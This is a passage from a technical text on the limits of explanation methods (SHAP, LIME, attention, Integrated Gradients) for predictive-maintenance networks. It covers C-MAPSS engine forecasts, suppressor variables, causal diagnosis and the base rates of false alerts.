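| LIME | low-pressure turbine outlet temperature, compressor outlet pressure, high-pressure turbine coolant flow, low-pressure compressor outlet temperature |
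| SHAP | bypass ratio, bleed enthalpy, high-pressure turbine coolant flow, low-pressure turbine coolant flow |
| L2X | high-pressure compressor outlet temperature, low-pressure turbine outlet temperature, corrected core speed |

No sensor appears in all three lists, so a crew would start its inspection in a different place depending on which method the software vendor had chosen. This doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, because they define importance differently.

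The quality measures also did not show which list to believe. SHAP scored best on selectivity and acumen, LIME and SHAP were nearly level on three other measures, and all three methods scored a perfect 1.00 on stability. Ndao and colleagues examined how six measures varied together across the experiments. Coherence and congruency rose when completeness and acumen fell. These four measures agree, because low values are good for the first two and high values are good for the other two. Stability sometimes conflicted with completeness and acumen, and selectivity had no consistent relation to the rest.

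A related C-MAPSS study, *Improving predictive maintenance*, used eleven measures and found that data preparation affects the quality of explanations, but the number of LSTM layers mostly does not.

### A single trust score

In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough* (2023), Kundu and Hoque tried to resolve disagreements between explanation methods with a single number. They compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which explains a forecast with an if-then rule, on a simple neural network and three other models trained on C-MAPSS. For an engine with 114 cycles left and a forecast of 111.87 cycles, SHAP gave sensor 9 as the strongest reason for a lower forecast, while LIME gave sensor 11. The Anchors rule had ten conditions.

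Kundu and Hoque ranked the three methods on fidelity, stability, identity and consistency, and merged the rankings into a trust score. One way to merge them is a Borda count, in which a method earns points for its rank on each measure. SHAP usually scored highest, but LIME did on another ten FD001 samples. They propose choosing the top-scoring method separately for each batch of ten forecasts. An engineer could then see SHAP scores on one alert and LIME scores on the next, although the two numbers don't mean the same thing.

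The choice of measures is a bigger problem. Three of the four give higher scores to explanations that stay the same, and only fidelity concerns the model. Suppose three methods are ranked on each measure, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If one method is a fixed list that always puts the compressor temperature first, it gets a total of six points for stability, identity and consistency and none for fidelity. It ranks above a faithful method that comes first on fidelity and second on the other measures, which gets five points.

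Even the fidelity measure is doubtful for neural networks. It counts how many of an explanation's top sensors also rank at the top by the model's true weights. A linear model has one weight for each sensor, but a neural network has thousands of weights and no true ranking of sensors to compare the explanation with. Kundu and Hoque leave testing the score on an LSTM to future work.

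## How memory and attention mislead

An LSTM reads a window from the oldest cycle to the newest, and its forecast depends on what remains in its memory at the end. Information about an early event must survive many memory updates to influence the forecast, and an explanation method that works backward from the forecast must pass through the same updates to reach that event. Some recurrent networks also have an attention layer, which gives each cycle a weight, and developers often display these weights as a heatmap. Either the memory or the attention layer can lead an engineer to focus on the wrong cycle.

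### Why gradients shrink toward the start of the window

In a recurrent network, a heatmap of plain gradients can favour recent readings, because a change in an early reading reaches the forecast only through the hidden states in between. By the chain rule, the gradient for the readings $x_t$ at cycle $t$ is

$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$

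where $T$ is the last cycle. The product has one factor for every step between the reading and the end of the window. If each factor is 0.8, then 30 steps leave $0.8^{30} \approx 0.001$, and the newest reading scores about 800 times as high as one 30 cycles older that had the same effect on the hidden state when it arrived. In a real network the factors are matrices, but the product shrinks in the same way if each of them shrinks what it multiplies.

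The LSTM's cell state can limit this decay. With the gates held fixed, each step multiplies the gradient along the cell state by the forget gate's value alone. A gate at 0.99 leaves 74 per cent of the gradient after 30 steps, while a gate at 0.8 again leaves about 0.1 per cent.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that the gates don't stop the scores of early readings from eventually disappearing. They approximate the factor for each step as $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)f_t$. This approximation is too pessimistic, because along the cell state the output gate and the tanh term apply only once, at the last cycle. Their experiments are more convincing than the derivation.

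### Forgotten events and untraced events

An early event can be missing from a heatmap because the network did not retain it, or because the explanation method failed to trace it even though the network relies on it. In the first case, the heatmap is correct and the fault is in the network. In the second, a pressure spike at cycle 5 might, for example, push an entry of the cell state to its limit. A slightly smaller spike would have done the same, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the forecast would be 40 cycles longer without the spike.

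The 2019 experiments contain both cases. Ismail and colleagues generated random noise for 100 variables over 100 time steps, then added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They trained networks to tell the classes apart and measured how well the gradient heatmaps overlapped with the data:

| Time steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
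|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the signal was at the start, the LSTM did little better than chance, so it had not learned to carry the signal to the end and a heatmap could not reveal it. When the signal was in the middle, the LSTM classified almost every example correctly but the heatmap still missed the signal, which is a failure of the heatmap method. The overlap figures look low even for the better network, partly because the measure compares the heatmap with the size of every reading, including noise, so even a perfect heatmap would score well below 1.

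One proposed remedy is input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives weighted averages of all the rows it has read so far instead of the current row alone, which gives every early reading a short route to the output. Limiting the attention to the last 10 steps delayed the fading of the scores but did not prevent it.

They also tested it on brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone identified the task no better than chance, so the rest period held no useful information. Yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's top-scored cells came from it. Deleting the LSTM's top 10 per cent of cells lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent, whereas deleting the modified network's top-scored cells lowered it by 6 per cent. The ordinary LSTM was therefore using readings that its own heatmap did not highlight.

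The remedy can't explain an alert from a network already in service, because it requires a different network. It also reduces accuracy on some data. When the signal's position varied from example to example, the modified LSTM reached 77.6 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent.

An engineer's software can test an existing network by replacing the first ten cycles of the window with healthy readings and running the forecast again. If the forecast changes sharply but the heatmap shows nothing for those cycles, the heatmap method has missed their influence. If the forecast doesn't change, the network has probably lost the information from those cycles, although later readings that carry the same information could also keep the forecast steady.

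### Right time step, wrong sensor

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended the synthetic data to 70 datasets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They varied the position and size of the signal and the kind of background noise. They applied ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Deep SHAP, to LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, a convolutional network for sequences and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, so forgetting cannot explain most of the attribution errors.

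The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable in them. On an engine, such a heatmap would show when something happened but not which sensor to check. With LSTMs, deleting the highest-scored input values lowered accuracy about as fast as deleting values in random order. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method.

Ismail and colleagues attribute the unclear heatmaps to the combination of time and variables in one table. The heatmaps were much clearer when a convolutional network processed the same table as an image, or when the team joined all the readings into a single series. They leave the exact mechanism open. As in the experiments by Baer and colleagues, a heatmap could also score lower for omitting planted cells that the network did not need.

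Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and variables separately. It first blanks out all variables at one time step and adds up how much the whole heatmap changes:

$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s}\big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(\bar{X}_t)\big|$

Here $R_{i,s}$ is the original score of variable $i$ at step $s$, and $\bar{X}_t$ is the window with step $t$ blanked out. For time steps where $\Delta_t$ passes a threshold, the method blanks out the variables one at a time and scores them in the same way. The final score of a cell is the product of the two. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the convolutional network, where 1 is perfect:

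| Method | Signal in a fixed block | Signal in a moving block |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Plain gradients | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradients, rescaled | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The gain is modest, and these figures don't cover the LSTM. Producing one rescaled heatmap for a window of 30 cycles and 14 sensors can require computing 450 heatmaps, although a version that scores all cycles and all sensors independently needs only 44. Because $\Delta_t$ measures changes in the heatmap and not in the forecast, any unfaithfulness in the underlying method also carries over to the rescaled heatmap.

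Later work rates Integrated Gradients more favorably. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found that common tests undervalue it because opposing contributions cancel. Suppose one reading lowers a forecast by 20 cycles and another raises it by 20. Deleting both leaves the forecast unchanged, so a heatmap that correctly found both looks useless. Their measure deletes readings one after another and adds up the size of every change, which gives 40. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, adapted 14 methods to explain changes between forecasts and found that Integrated Gradients often beat newer ones. In a deletion test of an LSTM on intensive-care records, replacing deleted readings with zeros produced more than twice as much total change as repeating the last known value, and the altered records were far less realistic.

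*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) shows that some newer methods designed for time series still fail when readings depend on their own past. If a rise in oil temperature is followed by a rise in bearing temperature, such a method can't distinguish a direct effect of the oil from one that acted only through the bearing.

### What an attention weight refers to

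In a recurrent network with attention, the forecast does not depend on the last hidden state alone. The attention layer gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum:

$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$

The attention weight on cycle 20 applies to $h_{20}$, which summarizes cycles 1 to 20, so a high weight doesn't necessarily mean that something happened at cycle 20. If a pressure spike at cycle 5 stays in memory, the attention layer can detect it in $h_{20}$, and an engineer who checks the records for cycle 20 will find nothing unusual. In a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the window backward, $h_{20}$ contains information from later cycles too. The weight also doesn't identify a sensor or show whether the forecast went up or down.

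### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) tested whether attention weights are faithful in LSTMs that classify text or answer questions about it. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the answer.

The attention weights agreed only loosely with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when the researchers replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately. The researchers suspect the LSTM's hidden states are the cause, because each may contain information from every word in the text.

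They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the answer. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, and usually found some. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", with the same result. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few telling words decide a positive answer, so moving the weights away from them changes it.

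Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention layer computes its weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose alternative weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

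They proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight and retrain. On two sets of news articles, performance hardly fell, so attention was doing almost nothing there and its weights could not explain much. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Train the same network from several random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they already varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
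- Train a second network to give the same answers as the original with weights as different as possible. This succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though the weights could not move as far as in the earlier search without affecting the answers.
- Give the weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, and check whether they help it.

The results of the last test, again as F1 scores, were:

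| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't make them an explanation of how the LSTM reached a particular answer, because a network with very different weights gave nearly the same answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this result should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

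In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022) adapted the equal-weights and simple-model tests from text models to a network that estimates the colour of the light in a video, and found that attention failed. They warn that equal weights may perform as well as learned ones because the learned weights were nearly equal to begin with. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the debate was unlikely to end soon, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* still calls the question contested.

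*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which inputs mattered when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. This objection seems right for failure alerts, especially since attention did worse than the alternatives in the deletion test on C-MAPSS. A developer who still wants to display the attention weights should at least retrain the network with all of them equal and check that the forecasts get worse.

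### One reading, several scores

When a system makes a forecast every cycle, a temperature recorded at cycle 100 appears in 30 successive windows, moving from newest reading to oldest, and receives a new score in each. If its gradient is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, it would fall to about a third of its initial value after five cycles even if nothing else changed. An engineer who compares Monday's heatmap with Friday's might therefore conclude that the temperature problem had eased.

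Some change between heatmaps is legitimate because each explains a different forecast. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, therefore look at relative scores. They call two overlapping heatmaps inconsistent if one gives a higher score than the other does to the first of two shared moments and a lower score to the second. A steady fade that reduces both scores would count as consistent.

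In one study, researchers placed recordings from five real datasets, including electricity demand and heart signals, at the top, middle or bottom of a larger table of noise to imitate a sliding window. They then compared how Integrated Gradients ranked the importance of the same readings in each position. Across the datasets, the average rank correlation between positions was 0.77 to 0.95 for the LSTM, 0.05 to 0.19 for a convolutional network and 0.03 to 0.32 for a transformer. For the last two models, the position of the recording largely determined which parts of it looked important.

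Balestra and colleagues attribute the LSTM's consistency to scores concentrating on the last few time steps wherever the recording was, which makes that consistency less reassuring. On one electricity dataset, a method that shuffles readings between examples found at most 4 per cent of the relevant cells in the LSTM's windows, which suggests that the bias toward recent readings isn't confined to plain gradients. The team used single-sensor recordings surrounded by artificial noise, so the figures may not apply to engines.

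Subtracting one heatmap from the next can explain why a forecast changed, provided the method's scores combine linearly and add up to the difference between the forecast and a fixed reference. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Kim and colleagues prove that the change in the forecast then equals the scores of the new readings, plus the changes in the scores of readings that both windows share, minus the old scores of readings that have dropped out.

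Suppose an RUL forecast falls from 60 cycles to 52. The newest row contributes −5, and the scores of the readings that both windows share fall by 6 in total. The row that left the window had a score of −3, so losing it adds 3, and −5 − 6 + 3 = −8. For the same reason, a real machine's forecast can rise when an old overheating event leaves the window, even though nobody has repaired anything.

Kim and colleagues also propose a version of Integrated Gradients that uses the previous windows as its reference, which keeps the altered inputs closer to real data. They developed it for classifiers. Their main example is hospital monitoring, where a 50 per cent risk of sepsis means something different if the previous estimate was 10 per cent than if it was 90. The method can also help when a sensor drops out and software repeats its last value. Standard heatmaps may highlight the repeated values only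 because they are recent, whereas an explanation of the change in risk gives more weight to the last genuine readings.

*DeltaSHAP* applies the same idea to patient monitoring with Shapley values. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) describes an earlier system that sent an alert when a patient's risk had risen at least 1.5-fold and was now 20 per cent or more. The system used one model for the alerts and others for the explanations, so the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts, as the paper acknowledges. A maintenance system that explains a change in RUL should apply the explanation method to the network that made both forecasts.

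## Why a highlighted sensor is not a diagnosis

Suppose the explanation attached to an alert ranks a bearing's temperature sensor first and has passed every test of faithfulness. The tests support the claim that the network relied on the bearing temperature. An engineer could easily conclude that the bearing is failing and the crew should replace it, but the tests don't support that conclusion, because they only alter numbers in a window of sensor data and nobody touches the machine.

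Published work often treats feature attributions as causal. *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (2025) presents SHAP as a way to understand the failure mechanism, and Cummins and colleagues describe a study that used SHAP for root-cause analysis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this causal reading a pervasive error. No standard method supports it without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated.

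A sensor's location can also mislead. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) tracks the compressor wear in FD001 with two readings, one of which is the coolant flow to the low-pressure turbine. That reading is a sound basis for a network's forecast, but a crew that opened the turbine would find no fault there.

### A worn bearing in a hot room

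Suppose a bearing's temperature $T$ is the sum of the room temperature $A$, 30 degrees of normal running heat and the extra heat $W$ that wear produces:

$T = A + 30 + W$

A model receives $T$ and $A$ and forecasts

$\text{RUL} = 125 - 5\,(T - A - 30)$

The expression in brackets equals $W$, so the model responds only to wear. The reference input is a healthy bearing at 50 degrees in a 20-degree room, with a forecast of 125 cycles. The alert comes when the bearing is at 70 degrees and the room at 30. Wear now adds 10 degrees, and the forecast is 75 cycles.

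Because the model is linear, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores, −100 for the bearing temperature and +50 for the room temperature. These scores are faithful to the model and add up to the 50-cycle drop. But the room temperature does not affect the wear, so the warmer room has not added 50 cycles to the bearing's life. The −100 is misleading too, because half of the bearing's 20-degree rise came from the room.

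The table shows what happens to the forecast when somebody changes the readings or the machine:

| Change | $T$ | $A$ | Forecast (cycles) | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 75 | worn |
| Replace $A$ with 20 in the software | 70 | 20 | 25 | worn |
| Cool the real room by 10 degrees | 60 | 20 | 75 | worn |
| Cool the housing by 10 degrees with a fan | 60 | 30 | 125 | worn |
| Replace the bearing | 60 | 30 | 125 | sound |

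Changing $A$ in the software gives a very different result from cooling the room, because cooling the room also cools the bearing. The fan produces the same forecast as a new bearing, but it doesn't repair anything.

### Suppressor variables

The room temperature in this example is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about wear, but the model needs it to remove the room's effect from the bearing temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the measurement.

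Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how much credit a suppressor gets in a simple problem. The answer $y$ is either −1 or 1. One input is $y$ plus noise, and the other is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

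$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$

In one of their settings, $c$ is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the ratio −1.01. The input that contains no information about the answer therefore gets slightly more weight, in magnitude, than the one that contains all of it. In other settings the ratio exceeds two in magnitude, so an engineer can't exclude suppressors by looking only at the top of a ranking.

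Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noises are correlated. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the classifier worse. Readable models can have the same problem. The bearing model is a single line of arithmetic, and it still gives the room temperature a weight of 5.

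Suppressors are especially likely in maintenance. Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that suppressors arise most naturally when a model predicts a cause from its effects. Condition monitoring usually works this way. For example, a model may infer bearing wear from a sensor that records the heat the wear produces.

A high score for outdoor temperature can therefore mean two opposite things. In the factory whose faults all happened in winter, temperature could be a proxy for the fault. The bearing model uses temperature to correct its forecasts so that they stay accurate in summer. The heatmaps could look the same, but a developer can tell the cases apart by checking whether outdoor temperature and failures are related in the training data.

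*Feature salience* (2026) warns developers against "correcting" a model that uses an input only as a suppressor. If a developer removed $A$ from the bearing model and assumed a 20-degree room, a sound bearing in a 30-degree room would read 60 degrees and get a forecast of 75 cycles, the same as the worn bearing.

Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each input and the forecast across many cases. If wear is no more common in hot rooms, the room temperature's covariance with the bearing forecast is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single forecasts from non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, transforms the weights from LIME, Kernel SHAP or gradients using the structure of the data. PatternLocal gave fewer false scores than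 other methods on a benchmark with known answers.

Martin and Haufe object that looking at inputs one at a time can miss real effects. If a machine fails only when two valves are in different positions, neither valve's position alone may be informative. Their alternative keeps the combinations but uses causal knowledge. In an ordinary Shapley value, the other readings are observations, so a hot room makes a hot bearing less alarming and the room seems to protect it. In cc-Shapley, the other readings are values that somebody has set:

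$I = E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $X_j$ is the reading under study and $S$ is a set of other readings. Setting the bearing temperature by hand reveals nothing about the room, so the room gets a score of zero. The method needs a correct causal diagram and up to two fitted models for every sensor and set. With 14 sensors, each sensor has 8,192 possible sets of other readings. The method also scores a reading's relation to the true outcome rather than to the network's forecast, so it can't show why the network sent an alert.

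Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, take a more tolerant view. They distinguish several kinds of relevance and treat them as separate questions, none of which is the correct one in general. Applied to the bearing, their distinctions give these answers:

| Kind of relevance | Room temperature | Bearing temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing this reading alone changes the forecast | yes | yes |
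| Marginal: this reading alone is informative about remaining life | no | yes |
| Conditional: it adds information when the other reading is available | yes | yes |
| Predictive: the best possible forecast is worse without it | yes | yes |
| Causal: changing it on the real machine changes the remaining life | no | no |

Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular explanation methods cannot reliably answer relevant questions about models. This is too harsh when a developer only wants to know which inputs a network uses, since the functional answers are correct. Their criticism is right for repairs, which depend on the causal row, where the answer is "no" even for the top-ranked sensor.

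### Operating conditions and correlated sensors

Switching between the six operating conditions in FD002 and FD004 changes the sensor readings far more than wear does. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) warns that scaling all the conditions together can make a change of altitude or throttle look like a structural anomaly. Many developers therefore rescale each sensor separately for each condition.

Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, measured how this choice affects SHAP scores, using boosted decision trees instead of a recurrent network. On FD004, the typical error fell only from 30.4 to 29.1 cycles, but the ranking changed completely. The table gives the average size of each input's contribution to the forecast, in cycles:

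| Input | Raw readings | Rescaled within each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engine age | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| Corrected fan speed | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Bypass ratio | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Static pressure at the compressor outlet | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Temperature at the compressor outlet | 1.0 | 6.4 |

An engineer who read the scores as a diagnosis would start with the fan if using the left column and the compressor if using the right, even though both columns describe the same engines. The scores barely changed across ten training seeds, so both rankings would have passed a stability test. Adeel concludes that such scores are only descriptive unless someone knows each component's wear state or intervenes on the engine.

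Correlated sensors cause a similar problem within a single condition, and duplicate sensors are the extreme case. In the milling data, speed and torque have a correlation of −0.88 because one falls as the other rises at constant power. If a blunt tool raises the torque, a network can detect the blunt tool from the drop in speed. The speed sensor then gets the high score even though nothing is wrong with the drive.

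### Leaked answers and faulty sensors

A network that also takes maintenance records as input can learn to predict failures from what technicians already suspected. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite medical models that predicted high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. The equivalent in a plant would be an alert that relies on last week's order for an extra vibration check. A faithful explanation would list that order as the most important input, and an engineer would learn only that a colleague had suspected a problem.

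Vibration data can leak the answer less visibly. If recordings from one bearing appear in both the training and the test data, a network can recognise the bearing and repeat its label. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. None reported putting all of a bearing's recordings in the same set, and most reported accuracies above 98 per cent. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent on bearings that were not in the training data. If a network recognises bearings, its heatmap could faithfully highlight a vibration that is peculiar to one bearing and unrelated to damage.

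An explanation can highlight a working sensor and miss a faulty one. Suppose the bearing is sound, at 60 degrees in a 30-degree room, but the room sensor has drifted and reads 20. The model forecasts 75 cycles. Compared with the reference, the bearing temperature scores −50 and is highlighted. The room temperature scores 0 and is not, because the false reading of 20 matches its reference value.

### Why a counterfactual is not a repair instruction

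Counterfactuals have the same weakness, and they look even more like advice. Suppose an engineer asks for the smallest change that would raise the bearing forecast from 75 to 100 cycles. The counterfactual lowers the bearing temperature by 2.5 degrees and raises the room temperature by 2.5 degrees. Heating the real room would also warm the bearing and leave the forecast unchanged. Wilming and colleagues prove that in their two-input problem, the nearest counterfactual generally changes the suppressor whenever the noises are correlated.

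An engineer could tell the software to hold the room temperature fixed, an option in the search by Karazian and colleagues. The counterfactual would then be a bearing 5 degrees cooler, which a small fan could achieve.

Researchers who study loan decisions have worked on this problem for years. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) separates improvement, which changes the true outcome, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026) gives an example of gaming, in which someone opens dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit score. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) describe such advice as fooling the predictor and recommend only actions that should improve the real situation. Identifying those actions again requires causal knowledge.

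A maintenance crew could unintentionally cause a wrong forecast. The fan clears the alert, so it looks like a successful repair, but it also hides later wear. When wear adds 20 degrees, the forecast should be 25 cycles, but with the fan running it is 75.

### Wind turbines: checking the scores against physics

Attributions can still be useful for maintenance when engineers compare them with known physics. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) trained models to predict a turbine's power output from wind speed, air density and turbulence, using two years of records from four turbines. They also built a simple physical model from the manufacturer's power curve, with standard corrections for density and turbulence. They then computed Shapley values for all the models and measured how closely each trained model's values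 followed the physical model's.

A large neural network had the lowest average error, 33.6 kilowatts compared with 43.8 for the physical model. But among models trained on a full year of data, agreement with the physical scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The model at the bottom of that range misrepresented most of the physical relationships. Changing only the random starting weights was enough to change what a network learned. *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models* (Letzgus, 2022), a shorter study of two turbines, found agreement as low as 0.47 for one large network. The large networks had the smallest errors in that study too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen them.

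The physical check also helped identify models that would stay accurate. For models trained on three months of data or less, the error on held-out data from the same period poorly predicted the error over a full test year, with a correlation of 0.26. Agreement with the physical model had a correlation of −0.63 with the full-year error, so models that agreed more with it tended to make smaller errors. Letzgus and Müller don't recommend maximising agreement, because the physical model is simplified and a network may be correct where the two differ.

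They then added an input for yaw misalignment, the angle between the wind and the direction the turbine faces. They inserted artificial misalignments into the data, so they knew how much each one reduced power. In one February record, the turbine needed attention even though it produced about 40 kilowatts more than its normal power curve. The Shapley values showed a loss from misalignment, which favourable air conditions had masked. In a September record, the turbine produced about 100 kilowatts less than the curve, and the Shapley values attributed the shortfall to the weather.

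The scores gave the wrong size for the loss when the reference input was the training average or zero, but they worked when the reference combined typical air conditions at the same wind speed with zero misalignment.

Inferring a cause from a score is much safer here than in the bearing example, because wind and misalignment affect power output, while a bearing's temperature is an effect of its wear. Letzgus and Müller limit the method to causes whose effects the model has learned correctly. They also call it robust against poorly calibrated sensors, which is plausible for a constant offset that was present during training, but a sensor that starts to drift afterwards would cause model errors, as it did in the bearing example.

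### What would support a diagnosis

To get from a score to a diagnosis, an engineer needs knowledge from outside the network, such as a causal diagram. For the bearing, the diagram has arrows from wear and room temperature to bearing temperature, but no arrows lead to wear. The diagram therefore shows bearing temperature as a symptom of wear and rules out room temperature as a cause of wear.

*A Survey on Proactive Customer Care* (2021) suggests having experts map possible root causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram that includes the probability of each link. The survey distinguishes a direct cause, such as excessive vibration, from a root cause, such as a technician installing the part badly. An attribution can highlight bad installation only if one of the inputs records it.

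Cases with known faults also provide evidence. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses simulated engines that include isolated faults in the fan, each compressor and each turbine. It first subtracts the readings expected under the current operating conditions. Doing the same for the bearing gives a single quantity, $T - A - 30$, which scores −50, so the room has no separate score. With labelled faults, developers can check whether a pattern of scores appears only when one component is worn. Concept bottlenecks learn from such labels directly. Neither approach covers a fault missing from the records.

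Physical tests can then separate the remaining possibilities. For the bearing alert, with readings of 70 and 30 degrees, an engineer could try these:

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the housing with a second thermometer | 60 degrees | the bearing's sensor reads too high |
| Measure the room with a second thermometer | 40 degrees | the room sensor reads too low |
| Cool the room by 10 degrees at the same load | the bearing cools to 60 degrees | the extra heat does not come from the room |
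| Check the vibration and the grease | signs of damage, metal particles | the bearing is worn |

If both sensors are correct, the extra 10 degrees are real, but either wear or poor lubrication could have caused them. The vibration and grease checks help distinguish the two, and the crew can confirm the result by inspecting the bearing after removing it. A normal temperature after the replacement is weaker evidence of wear, because the crew will have renewed the grease at the same time.

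## Why an explanation is not a measure of confidence

An attribution shows why a network forecast a failure, but not how likely the forecast is to be right. Software computes the attribution scores from the network, the window and a reference input, so wrong forecasts get explanations just as right ones do. If a network forecasts 125 cycles until failure for a healthy reference engine and 40 for a second engine, the second engine's Shapley values add up to −85, whether it actually fails in 40 cycles or in 110.

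### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and 10 of them will fail within the alert's time horizon. The network catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Will not fail | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

Of about 58 alerts, 9 (15 per cent) are correct. Most are false because sound machines are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are real failures.

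An explanation changes this 15 per cent chance that an alert is right only if explanations tend to look different for true and false alerts. Often they don't, because the network sends a false alert when a healthy machine's readings resemble those of a failing one. If compressor temperature ranks first in two-thirds of true alerts and two-thirds of false ones, an alert that ranks it first still has a 15 per cent chance of being right.

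The chance that an alert is right also depends on how common failures are in the fleet. If 100 of the 1,000 machines were going to fail, the same network would send 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so 67 per cent of its alerts would be right. A given window would get the same forecast and the same heatmap in either fleet. On a test set with equal numbers of failing and healthy machines, 95 per cent of the alerts would be right. An engineer should therefore ask how common failures were in the data behind a vendor's figure.

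### What a false alert costs

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on the cost of maintenance. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, compare the cost $m$ of preventive maintenance with the cost $f$ of an unexpected failure. A true alert saves $f - m$, and a false one wastes $m$. With $TP$ true alerts and $FP$ false ones, servicing every flagged machine saves money if

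$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$

The right-hand side is the precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If a failure costs $100,000, the company in the example saves money only if a service costs less than about $15,400.

Most crews would inspect a machine before servicing it. If an inspection costs a fraction $\lambda$ of the maintenance, the condition becomes

$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + \lambda FP}$

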